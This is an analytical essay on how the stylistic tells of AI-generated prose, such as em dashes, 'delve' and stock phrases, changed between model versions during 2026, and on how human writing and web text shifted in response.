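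Kernion thought the reward signals were the cause. Some favour explanations that help an AI model, and others favour explanations that people find easy to follow. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward short, readable explanations to compensate. Kernion thought Opus 5.5 had a better balance and wrote better than any Claude model since Opus 4.6, though not necessarily better than Opus 4.6 itself.

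Anthropic had already recorded a similar trait in an earlier model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized in *Section 7*, includes traits that the model identified in itself after reading staff discussions about it. One was a "dense writing style" of compressed technical prose. This fits Kernion's account, although Anthropic presented the observations as illustrations and a model's description of itself is weak evidence.

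Outside researchers have proposed the same cause. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word combinations, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that drop "that", as in "the report the committee wrote". The effects were smaller in essays, and models differed noticeably. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) quotes their view that training for "math, code, and reasoning" rewards dense information over successful communication. Their measurements support their description of the prose better than their explanation, since nobody outside the companies can vary the training and see what changes. The paper also appeared a month after Kernion's remarks, so the two explanations may not be independent.

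The model-testing platform Arena found that Claude Opus 5.5 used about 95% fewer em dashes than Opus 5, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026). Anthropic hasn't said whether it targeted em dashes. Such a large drop in the most notorious tell looks deliberate, especially since Graphite counted only 4% fewer tells overall. But semicolons, which few people complain about, also fell by 73%, and sentences became shorter. A general reward for readable prose could have produced all three changes, because shorter sentences need fewer dashes and semicolons.

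The Antislop Sampler shows that software can suppress a phrase without retraining the model. The Wikipedia editors' remark that the newest models are "hard coded" to avoid the dash is therefore technically plausible, but no company has confirmed it. A model trained well enough to avoid the dash could produce the same output as one with a filter.

### New habits and other side effects

When a model stops using a stock phrase, a similar one often remains or takes its place. Сизов (2026), in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»*, a Ukrainian report on Graphite's study, notes that Opus 5.5 avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still writes "it's more than X, it's Y". Graphite found one form of the second pattern 98 times as often in Opus 5.5's articles as in human ones. GPT-6 Astra uses similar constructions, defining a subject as "not simply" one thing or recommending something "rather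 than relying on" another. A training penalty on the exact wording of "it's not X, it's Y" could produce this result. The same result could also occur if a model had always used both forms and lost only one. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the similar patterns in the previous version of the model too.

Graphite compared how often Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 use some phrases. Opus 5.5 uses "is genuinely" far less than Opus 5 did, but uses "can help you" eight times as often. The two phrases have little in common, so one probably didn't replace the other. A new round of training can also add a tell unrelated to the ones it removes.

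A programmer's blog post, *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, reports that Opus 5 put double hyphens in its comments where earlier models had put em dashes, which looks like a direct replacement. The programmer found this by searching a database of past coding sessions. The best evidence came from a session in which the programmer switched from Claude Fable to Opus 5 partway through, after Fable had written 11 em dashes in comments. As far as the programmer knew, nothing else in the setup changed, although some coding tools give each model different hidden instructions.

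Yet Arena found that Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in ordinary chat. If training caused the change in code comments, its effect was confined to code. The goblin habit, by contrast, spread well beyond the Nerdy personality. A company that tests for a habit in only one kind of writing could easily miss it in another.

Style training can also change what a model communicates. Moonshot AI warns that its rubric may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The rubric rewards a single direct answer and discourages disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" on the grounds that they are often empty. A disclaimer that appears in every answer is a tell and gives the reader no information. But penalizing the words also discourages the model from using them only when it is likely to be mistaken, which would be useful to the reader.

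The same risk applies to Claude, whose system prompt treats "honest caveat" as a stock phrase to avoid. Deleting the phrase does no harm if the caveat itself stays. To check whether it does, a developer would have to ask the model questions of varying difficulty before and after the style training, and compare how often it expressed doubt about its wrong answers.

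## What changes between model versions

The em dash has almost disappeared from the writing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, but the total number of tells of AI writing has hardly fallen. Several organizations measured this in the second half of 2026 by counting the same features in the writing of successive versions of a model. Their counts also allow a rough test of whether the public stereotype of AI writing caused the change.

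### How Graphite counts tells

The largest comparison is *AI Tells*, which Graphite published in September 2026 and updated on 1 October. Graphite is a digital marketing agency that helps clients rank well in search engines and AI answers, so it stands to gain from attention to the subject. But anyone can download its articles and lists of tells and repeat the counts.

Graphite took 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT's release and had nine models each write 10,000 articles on the same topics. According to Сизов, the models worked from summaries of the human articles. Without matched topics, a collection with more health articles would seem to overuse the word "patients". Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model got the same prompt, which didn't ask it to imitate human writers or avoid known tells of AI writing.

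The summaries may have contained some AI phrasing. For an earlier study, Graphite had GPT-5 summarize each human article in 100 words. If Graphite did the same here, a little of GPT-5's wording could have passed into every model's articles. That might inflate the number of tells, but it would affect old and new versions alike.

Graphite counts a word, or a phrase of two or three words, as a tell if the model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers and it appears in enough articles. Graphite also counts *frames*, patterns with gaps of up to three words, such as "less like a _ and more like", which Claude Opus 5 used about 105 times as often as people did. Across the nine models, Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells, and 65% of them were tells for only one model family.

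The number of tells is a crude measure because a ratio of 2 counts as much as a ratio of 105. A model could use all its strongest habits half as often and still have the same number of tells. It could also lose a tell because a ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.9, which no reader would notice.

Graphite's *word-distribution divergence* doesn't have this problem. It compares how often two collections of text use each single word, and a lower score means that they are more alike. A common measure of this kind is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

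D = ½ Σ p ln(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q ln(q ÷ m)

Here p is a word's share of all the words in the human articles, q is its share in the model's articles, m is the average of p and q, and Σ means adding up the results for every word. D is zero if every word has the same share in both collections.

In a measure like this, common words can matter more than notorious ones. If people use a word once per 1,000 words and the model uses it twice, that word adds about 0.000085 to D. A word that people use once per million words and the model uses 100 times per million adds only about 0.000032. The rare word is a far stronger tell when it appears, but most text doesn't contain it. A model can therefore move closer to human writing overall while keeping thousands of tells.

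### Fewer dashes, nearly as many tells

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Graphite added it to the comparison nine days later, using the 9,974 topics for which it had matching articles. Franzen gives most of the absolute figures:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | −99.5% |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | −4% |
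| Word-distribution divergence | 0.064 | 0.052 | −19% |
| Mannered-prose score (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | −37% |

Opus 5.5 uses about one em dash in 67,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Opus 5 already used em dashes about as often as the human writers did, so Opus 5.5 is less like them in this respect.

The small drop in the number of tells continues a longer decline, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6. The mannered-prose score is less certain than the counts because Graphite had Opus 5, one of the models under test, rate articles on 1,000 of the topics on a scale of 0 to 100.

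The vocabulary of OpenAI's models, by contrast, moved away from human writing overall. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.109 for divergence, compared with 0.101 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its word choice is also further from human writing than GPT-4.1's was. Astra has about 3,700 tells, slightly more than Sol. Yet it uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. A reader who checked only for these would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had come to write more like humans.

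OpenAI's models have gone from using the dash more often than people do to using it much less. In Freeburg's essays, McGill University notes, GPT-4.1 used it 3.28 times as often as people did. Graphite found that Astra uses it at 0.12 times the human rate, 95% less than GPT-5, so GPT-5 must have used it at about 2.4 times the human rate (0.12 ÷ 0.05). The two studies used different human samples, so the difference between 3.28 and 2.4 may mean little. The fall from 2.4 to 0.12 is too large to come from the choice of sample, and Graphite used the same sample for both models.

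The tells themselves also changed. Of all the tells Graphite found in Sol or Astra, only 45% were in both. This sounds like more turnover than it is, because the percentage is a share of the two lists combined. If each model had about 3,700 tells, the number they share, s, follows from

s = 0.45 × (3,700 + 3,700 − s)

which gives s ≈ 2,300. About 62% of Sol's tells therefore survived in Astra, while roughly 1,400 disappeared and as many new ones took their place. Some of these probably just crossed the twofold threshold. Others changed far too much for that. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. "It's just sort of different," Graphite's chief executive, Ethan Smith, told Franzen about the changes between versions.

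In July 2026, *The Economist* found that Claude was the only one of the chatbots that used more em dashes than professional writers. That finding was soon out of date, because by the end of September Anthropic's newest Opus model hardly used them.

### Why chat answers have more dashes than articles

Arena, which collects models' answers to questions from the public, found a similar drop in Claude's em dashes but much higher rates than Graphite did. According to IT之家, Arena counted punctuation in replies from August and September 2026 that were written with a high reasoning setting. Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.8. These rates are about five times Graphite's for Opus 5 and more than 50 times Graphite's for Opus 5.5.

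The kind of writing probably explains much of this. A chat answer can use dashes to separate a term from its explanation or add a conversational aside, both of which are less useful in an article. *Which AI Models Are Addicted to Em Dashes?* describes a test by Mike Chambers, who gave 27 models five conversational prompts on topics such as remote work. The Claude models from version 4.5 on averaged 10 to 13 em dashes per 1,000 words, close to Arena's figure for Opus 5.

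The wording of a request can matter even more, as Freeburg's ban on Markdown showed with Opus 4.6, so no single number describes how often Claude uses the dash. The change between versions is more informative, provided both get the same requests.

Graphite's design is better for comparing models because every model wrote about the same topics. Arena's users choose their own questions, so Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may have received different ones. However, Arena's count is closer to what people see when they use a chatbot. Replies averaged about 6.9 em dashes for Opus 5 and about 0.4 for Opus 5.5.

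Arena tracked 12 measures of writing and judged that 10 had improved, based on its own view of good prose. It's reasonable to count shorter sentences as an improvement in an answer about a tax form, but a literary critic might disagree.

### Fewer dashes without sounding more natural

Em dash use fell later in Anthropic's more powerful Fable line. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asked each model the same 900 questions in English and compared their default styles. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, averaged about one per 20 replies, a drop of 99%.

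Fable 5.2's replies were more direct than Fable 5.1's and 43% shorter. Among the models in the test, Fable 5.2 ranked at the 86th percentile for putting the answer first, up from the 36th for Fable 5.1. But it ranked at the 47th percentile for how informative its replies were, down from the 96th for Fable 5.1.

When Artificial Analysis compared the two versions for naturalness, Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of 25% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 used 99% fewer em dashes, but by this measure it did not sound more like a person.

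The shorter replies may be part of the reason. A person who explains something usually adds an example or a qualification, and a reply without them can seem curt. Dashes may also make a reply sound more natural. If OpenAI once added them because users liked them, as Altman said, some readers may still like them when they aren't looking for signs of AI. The test can't separate these explanations because the length and content of the replies changed along with the punctuation.

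The Fable results also show why tells should not all be treated as one habit. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) described the first Fable as "slow and hard to understand" and found Fable 5.1 different. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 提示指南*, the Chinese version of its guide for developers, describes a model that rarely uses stock phrases or unexplained jargon, and that uses less bold text and fewer lists than earlier models. Yet Fable 5.1 still used more than six em dashes per reply. Anthropic had evidently reduced several habits that people complain about before the most notorious one, the em dash, disappeared.

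### A test for deliberate targeting

Counts of stylistic tells before and after a release can show that a model changed, but not why. If the public stereotype caused the change, well-known tells should decline in frequency faster than equally strong tells that few readers have noticed.

The comparison has to use equally strong tells because the strongest ones tend to weaken even when no one tries to remove them. A phrase may be one model's strongest tell partly through an accident of training, such as a batch of example answers that happened to contain it. The next version's training may not repeat that accident, so the phrase becomes less common.

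A simple way to make the comparison is

extra drop = (named tell's old rate ÷ its new rate) ÷ (unnamed tell's old rate ÷ its new rate)

A result of 1 means that both fell equally fast. Arena's figures for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 offer a fairly good pair. The em dash is notorious, while the semicolon can often do the same job and attracts few complaints. The em dash fell from 15.2 to 0.8 and the semicolon from 6.10 to 1.64, so the extra drop is

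(15.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (6.10 ÷ 1.64) ≈ 19 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 5.1

Use of the dash fell about five times as steeply as use of the semicolon. But the two habits may not have been equally strong at first, because that depends on how often people use each mark in similar answers.

A rate below the human baseline is another sign of targeting. If a company trained its model to resemble human writing, the pressure to use a word or punctuation mark less should ease once the model used it about as often as people do. A penalty on the mark itself would keep pushing the rate down. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5 already used dashes at close to the human rate and Opus 5.5 used almost none, so the aim can't have been to make such articles match human ones. Anthropic may instead have trained Opus 5.5 against dashes in its chat answers, where they were much more common, and the change may have spread to articles.

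The evidence for other tells is weaker. These are the changes from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5:

| Feature | Do readers know it as a tell? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Em dash in articles | Yes | −99.5% |
| Em dash in chat | Yes | −95% |
| "Is genuinely" in articles | Many Claude users do | −96% |
| Semicolon in chat | Hardly | −73% |
| Combined strength of 11 familiar tells | Yes | −6% |
| Number of all tells | Mostly not | −4% |
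| "Can help you" in articles | No | 8 times as frequent |

Graphite separately tracks 11 familiar tells, including formulaic endings and words that people associate with AI. Their strength measures how well they distinguish the model's articles from the human ones. That strength fell only slightly more than the number of all tells did, though the two percentages measure different things. If the em dash is one of the 11, its near absence may now help distinguish Opus 5.5 and so hide part of the change. Still, there is no sign here that Anthropic removed familiar tells across the board in this version.

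Over a longer period, the familiar tells seem to have fallen faster. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, their combined strength dropped by 53%, while the number of tells dropped by 32%. In the original study, which ended with Opus 5, the average strength of the familiar tells fell by 21% to 50% in the three model families.

Astra fits the prediction better than Opus 5.5 does. It uses the familiar tells, taken together, less often than human writers do, although its total number of tells went up. One would expect this if OpenAI had worked from a list of well-known habits and left the rest alone. But Astra also uses what Graphite calls corrective framing, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as human writers. Corrective framing is closely related to the notorious "it's not X, it's Y", so if OpenAI targeted that pattern, it did so narrowly.

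Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that AI companies probably test for particular habits and try to remove them, but called this a guess. Graphite's open data would allow a stronger test than the averages do. Researchers could mark which of Opus 5's tells Wikipedia's guide had listed before Opus 5.5 came out, and pair each with an unlisted tell of the same strength and frequency. If the listed tells fell faster across hundreds of pairs, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

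### Other possible causes

A change in training is the most likely cause of the fall in words such as "genuinely". The system prompt in Anthropic's chat apps has instructions against such words, but it is unlikely to explain these results. Artificial Analysis added no system prompt to its 900 questions. Graphite used its own fixed prompt and almost certainly generated so many articles through the API, where the apps' instructions don't apply. In those articles, Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5.

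Shorter answers don't explain the disappearance of the em dash. Opus 5.5's chat replies are longer than Opus 5's, averaging 481 words instead of 453. Fable 5.2's replies are only 57% as long as Fable 5.1's, but at Fable 5.1's rate of dashes per word, they would still average about 3.6 dashes (6.4 × 0.57) instead of the actual 0.05.

A more serious possibility is that full stops replaced most of the missing em dashes and semicolons. In Arena's count, the average sentence fell from 12.14 words in Opus 5 to 10.03 in Opus 5.5, which means roughly 17 more sentences per 1,000 words. That increase is close to the drop in em dashes and semicolons, which was about 19 per 1,000 words.

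If so, Anthropic might have rewarded short sentences and lost the dashes as a side effect. Suppose the model had created its 17 extra sentences by splitting old ones at em dashes and semicolons, without favouring either mark. Both would then have fallen by about 81%:

17.3 ÷ (15.2 + 6.1) ≈ 0.81

If a general preference for short sentences explained the change, it would have left 2.9 em dashes and 1.1 semicolons per 1,000 words. The actual figures are 0.8 and 1.6, so em dashes fell further than this explanation predicts and semicolons fell less. The preference could account for much of the change in chat answers, but probably not all of it. It explains the articles even less well, since they contain almost no dashes in 67,000 words.

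New training data is another possible cause, since each model learns from more recent text than the last. But for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026, and found that em dashes and other tells of AI writing had become more common. A model that simply copied the newer web would use more of them. A company could have removed AI text from its training data or bought better prose, but good human prose would still contain dashes.

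Newer data also includes many articles about how to recognize AI writing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *10 Signs of AI Writing That 99% of People Miss* suggests that models have read these guides and "know what to watch out for". If so, the stereotype would affect models directly, without any decision by a company. Fable 5.1 is strong evidence against this. Willison notes that its training data ran to June 2026, more than a year after the em dash became notorious, yet it still used 6.4 em dashes per reply. A model can learn that a habit is seen as a sign of AI writing and still keep it, unless something in its training rewards it for stopping.

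General preference training is the hardest alternative to rule out, because it could carry the stereotype into the model without anyone at the company intending it. Raters who know the em dash as a sign of AI may choose the answer without it, which teaches the model to avoid it. Use of the named tells would then fall faster than use of the unnamed ones, and might well fall below the human baseline, just as it would under a deliberate penalty. The test above can therefore show that something acted on the named tells in particular, but not whether the cause was an engineer's decision or raters' preferences.

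A general preference for more natural writing is a less plausible cause in Fable 5.2, since that model lost the comparison on naturalness. A preference for brief, direct answers fits better, because it could explain why the model puts the answer first and drops asides, many of which would have been set off by dashes. But that preference would have to be very strong to remove 99% of the dashes.

Both companies' users had complained about em dashes since 2025, but their use fell in OpenAI's models well before it fell in Claude. As late as August 2026, Opus 5 was still using 15 per 1,000 words in chat. If public irritation was the cause, it took about a year and a half to affect Claude. Public complaints may give companies a reason to act, but other priorities seem to determine when they do. The drop in Claude also came with a new model, Opus 5.5, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents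 as the first in a new family, with 40% lower running costs than Opus 5. Dash use was therefore one of many things that could have changed with the training method.

A company can also target a style deliberately without responding to the public stereotype. The mannered-prose score fell by 37%, and Anthropic had described mannered prose as a fault in its guide to Fable 5.1 three weeks before it released Opus 5.5. Few people outside the company used the term. Anthropic's writers and engineers may simply dislike mannered prose, and they could dislike the em dash too.

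The evidence that something affected em dashes specifically is strong for both companies' models. For the other familiar tells, the evidence is moderate in OpenAI's models and weak in Opus 5.5. It is reasonable to infer from the complaints and from Altman's remarks about dashes that the public stereotype led to the change, but neither company has released the training records that would confirm it.

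### What grows in place of the old tells

The clearest cases of displacement in Graphite's update are phrases about helpfulness, such as "can help you" and "is especially helpful". Opus 5.5 uses the second phrase 12 times as often as Opus 5 did.

Other tells are very strong in Opus 5.5 but not clearly new. It uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers, and the frame "why _ matters" 92 times as often. Graphite's original study had already found that Opus 5 tended to mark things as important with superlatives such as "single most". The habit of telling readers what is important therefore seems to have carried over between versions. "This matters" may only be its latest form, though readers who see the phrase often may take it for the new "delve". Counting it as displacement would require evidence that Opus 5 used the phrase less.

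The same caution applies to "dependable", at 23 times the human rate, and "looking ahead the", at 40 times. Readers can easily mistake a list of a new model's tells for a list of tells that first appeared in that model. Wikipedia's guide lists "dependable" as a sign of GPT-6, so the word is also common in another company's model.

Astra has different tells. According to Сизов, it often describes "another dimension" of a subject and hedges its claims about benefits. It also uses "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 uses "the most powerful" 24 times as often as Astra. Astra has drifted towards qualification, while Opus 5.5 still favours superlatives. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both been training only towards ordinary human prose, their models should have become more alike.

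Displacement can also happen in punctuation. For example, Opus 5 uses double hyphens in code comments where earlier Claude models used em dashes. A similar swap could make the drop in em dashes in Opus 5.5's articles look larger than it is. But Graphite treats the double hyphen as a form of the em dash, so if its count includes double hyphens, the drop is real. The full stops in Arena's replies are harder to judge. Readers who disliked the dashes may welcome them at first, until they start to notice the long runs of ten-word sentences too.

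A count like Graphite's would miss some new habits. For example, readers have remarked informally that newer models invent hyphenated adjectives. Individual words such as "trust-heavy" and "audit-shaped" are too rare to reach the threshold, although someone who reads both will notice the resemblance. To measure the habit, a researcher would have to count all hyphenated adjectives that no dictionary lists and compare their combined rate with the rate in human writing.

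## How human writers adapt, and how their text returns to training data

In spring 2024 the word "delve" began to disappear from scientific abstracts, weeks after researchers had pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT. Writers seem to have been responding to the stereotype. But newer models also stopped using the word, and the abstracts alone can't show which change contributed more to the decline. The answer matters for later models because they train partly on what people publish now.

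### The fall of "delve"

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of all 1,294,653 papers submitted to arXiv from January 2018 to December 2024. For each month, they calculated how often a word appeared per 10,000 abstracts. They focused on words that two studies had linked to ChatGPT in March and April 2024, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "meticulous". On average, these words became less common from April 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" had peaked between January and March.

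The use of "significant" kept rising, although Geng and Trotta had named it in April 2024 as a word ChatGPT uses unusually often. They suggest that the word is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and that fewer researchers had seen their warning. Their paper had 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two studies that named the other words.

Other researchers had attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early, since a new model would take time to affect published abstracts. This is a good argument about how the decline started, but it is weaker on why such words stayed rare, because many authors must have switched to newer models later that year.

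A longer record shows that well-known words didn't all fall. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. These are their rates per 10,000 words:

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

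Papers that quote chatbots don't explain the 2024 peak in "delve", because the word appeared 0.59 times per 10,000 words even in papers that didn't mention language models in their abstracts or introductions. A bad reputation may have contributed to the word's later decline, but "underscore" kept rising even though it had also been named as a hallmark of ChatGPT's prose.

### A model of writers who fear detection

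Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, study mathematically how people write when sounding like AI carries a penalty. The penalty can come from a school's detection software or from a reader who distrusts "delve". They make these main assumptions:

- The detector flags a text that has too much of one feature, and writers know exactly where the limit is.
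- The version of a text that AI would write has more of this feature than the version the person would write alone.
- Each writer decides what share of the work to give to AI, and the draft is a weighted average of the two versions.
- The writer can then edit the draft to reduce the feature, but editing has a cost.

The writer chooses the share and the amount of editing that give the highest value of

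quality − penalty if flagged − cost of writing by hand − cost of editing

Suppose a writer uses one suspicious word per page, AI uses nine, and a detector flags any page with more than three. If AI writes half of a page, the page has five on average. The writer can avoid the flag by editing out two of them, or by having AI write only a quarter of the page, which lowers the average to three (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1).

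Under Theorem 4, access to AI never reduces the feature in anyone's writing, and adding a detector afterwards never increases it. For some writers, the feature rises with access to AI and then falls when the detector is added. This is roughly what one would expect from the assumptions.

A detector can lead some people to use AI more. Someone whose own prose has enough em dashes to be flagged has to edit whether or not they use AI. Because that editing also removes one of the drawbacks of AI text, it may now make sense for them to let AI write more of the draft. A detector can also lower the quality of writing, for instance when a writer gives up useful help from AI to avoid being flagged. A decline in tells therefore doesn't show that people are using AI less or writing better.

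To find out whether the rise and fall of style words is new, Jagadeesan and colleagues sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts for each month from 2013 to 2025. They divided the period from October 2014 to September 2025 into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they selected the 100 words whose frequency in the second year was least likely given the first, and used a language model to sort them into style words and topic words.

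Many more style words rose and then fell in the last window, which began in October 2022, than in any earlier one. The number of topic words that did so changed much less. A word selected because it was unusually common in one year will often fall back the next year by chance, but that should happen in every window, so it can't explain the difference.

Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause, and that newer models may simply use the words less. Their theory can't identify the cause either, because it assumes that the AI's version of a text never changes.

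### Three causes of a fall

A word can become rarer in published text for at least three reasons:

- **Editing:** people who use AI delete the word from its output, or tell the model not to use it.
- **Avoidance:** people who write without AI stop using the word.
- **Model change:** newer models produce the word less often.

If a is the share of text that comes from AI, m is the model's rate for the word, k is the fraction of its uses that survive editing, and h is the rate in text written without AI, then

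published rate = a × m × k + (1 − a) × h

The CHI figures suggest that avoidance played a small part in the fall of "delve". Suppose AI wrote 20% of the text in 2024, and people writing without it still used the word at the 2022 rate of 0.07. They would have contributed 0.8 × 0.07 ≈ 0.056 to the total of 0.64. If they had all then stopped using the word, that would explain just under a tenth of the fall to 0.06. Avoidance could explain more only if many people had first picked up "delve" from chatbots and then dropped it.

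That leaves editing and model change, which a count of published words can't separate. Because the formula multiplies m by k, the published rate is the same whether models use a word half as often or authors delete half of its uses.

There is good evidence that the models changed. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT, and found that newer models had abandoned "delve" and "intricate". Authors who polish an abstract with one of these newer models will probably not get "delve", even if they have never heard of its reputation.

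The use of less notorious words has changed in similar ways. "Together" became much rarer in real abstracts and then rapidly more common, which matches how older and newer models differ in their preference for it. Few authors can have avoided the word for fear of sounding like a chatbot. "Furthermore" rose sharply and has recently returned almost to its earlier trend. Most of the models tested strongly favour it, but GPT-5 nano doesn't.

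Geng and colleagues also estimated how much of the text in abstracts resembles each model's output. The share resembling GPT-3.5 rose and then fell. But their calculation treats abstracts as a mixture of human text and unedited model output. If people writing abstracts had kept using GPT-3.5 but deleted the words it overuses, their editing could have looked like a switch to another model in the results.

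The em dash is a better test than "delve" because it became notorious more than a year before the newest models stopped using it. Kosch and colleagues counted every kind of dash used between words, so that typesetting changes wouldn't distort the result. The rate in CHI papers rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest in the conference's history. If CHI kept to its usual September deadline, the press was already writing about the "ChatGPT hyphen" about six months before authors submitted the 2026 papers.

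Kosch and colleagues treat the 2026 figure as provisional because it comes from a single year and may partly reflect changes in how the papers were produced. If it holds up, it suggests that a habit's bad reputation does little to reduce its use while models still produce it, and that "delve" also stayed rare mainly because models changed. However, authors may keep dashes because they find them useful, whereas "delve" is easy to replace. Graphite found that GPT-6 Astra uses far fewer dashes than people do, so papers written with it should help show whether dashes now decline as "delve" did.

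### Imitation and avoidance

*Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) uses the linguist Asif Agha's term *enregisterment* for the process by which people come to recognize a set of language features as typical of a kind of speaker or source. Once people recognize "sounds like ChatGPT" as a style, they can imitate, mock or avoid it, much as they might with a regional accent.

The best evidence of imitation comes from speech, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that "delve", "meticulous", "boast" and "comprehend" are appearing more often in everyday conversation. Kosch and colleagues cite research by Yakura and colleagues, who found such words becoming more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. The Yakura study compared the increase with an estimate of what would have happened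 without ChatGPT, so it is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count.

Evidence that writers avoid a style associated with AI is mostly anecdotal and doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Fortune (2025) reported that many academics were avoiding words associated with AI. Pal (2026) writes in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that AI detectors have led writers to reconsider their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation, since polished human prose can be mistaken for a machine's. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention tools that insert typos automatically.

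For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that software would check their text for AI. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's answer. On a scale where 1 means the whole submission matches something the chatbot wrote, the warned group averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978.

Judges who saw one piece from each group picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. Tabach reports this as statistically significant, but the test treats 1,999 judgments as independent when they concern only 41 texts. A few unusually natural pieces could have produced the result. The writers also had nothing to lose if the software flagged them, unlike a student or job applicant who faces a penalty for seeming to use AI.

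Writers have to know about a feature of AI writing to avoid it deliberately, but they can imitate one without noticing. The same person might therefore stop using "delve" and start using "significant" more. If many people do this, human writing will move away from AI writing in its well-known features and towards it in the less familiar ones.

Avoiding a feature associated with AI writing can also strengthen the stereotype. Suppose a model and human writers both use one em dash per 1,000 words. If people then halve their use to escape suspicion, the model will use em dashes at twice the human rate although it hasn't changed, and writers who keep using them as before will become easier to suspect.

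### How far AI-associated words have spread

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for the same kind of change in news writing. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini received the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and wrote a continuation of each. Juzek compared these continuations with the real second halves. In English, a form of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the real second halves.

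Juzek then took the 20 content words the model most overused in each language and measured how often they appeared in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of comparison words that the model didn't overuse fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian, but fell by 33.2% in Persian.

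The mix of news sites in the collection changed over the years, and Juzek couldn't correct for this because the sentences have no record of their source. That may explain some of the falls and perhaps some of the rises. Many of the words had also been rising slowly before ChatGPT. Juzek therefore makes no strong causal claim. Some of the increase may also come from pasted chatbot text.

Pew Research Center found larger changes on the web. These are rates per 10,000 words on pages known to have been published after ChatGPT's release:

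| Feature | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.79 | 5.32 | 11.19 |
| 27 words and phrases typical of AI | 11.94 | 25.66 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.90 | 2.36 |

The first column is the least reliable because only 10% to 15% of the pages in a typical sample carried a publication date, and few of the dated pages in early 2023 can have been new. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the share of all .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Em dashes doubled, but words typical of AI hardly increased. This would be expected if newer models used less of the old vocabulary but still used the dash.

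The rise in dashes doesn't require any change in how people write. In July 2026, 35% of the dated pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Suppose those pages contained 35% of the words and human pages still had about 5 dashes per 10,000 words. To reach the overall rate of 11.19, the AI pages would need

(11.19 − 0.65 × 5) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23

per 10,000 words, or 2.3 per 1,000. That is less than Claude Opus 5 used in Graphite's articles, so AI pages could easily account for the whole increase.

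### Back into training data

Some of this writing will reach later models through the web text they train on. If s is the share of training text that comes from AI, and R is how many times as often AI uses a feature as people do, then

rate in the mixture ÷ human rate = (1 − s) + s × R

Pew Research Center detected signs of AI authorship in 10% of all pages in July 2026. If AI wrote the same share of a model's training text and used a tell ten times as often as people, the tell would appear in that text at 1.9 times the human rate. A model that had only learned to predict the text would use the tell at about that rate. If AI used the tell only twice as often as people, the rate would be just 10% above the human rate.

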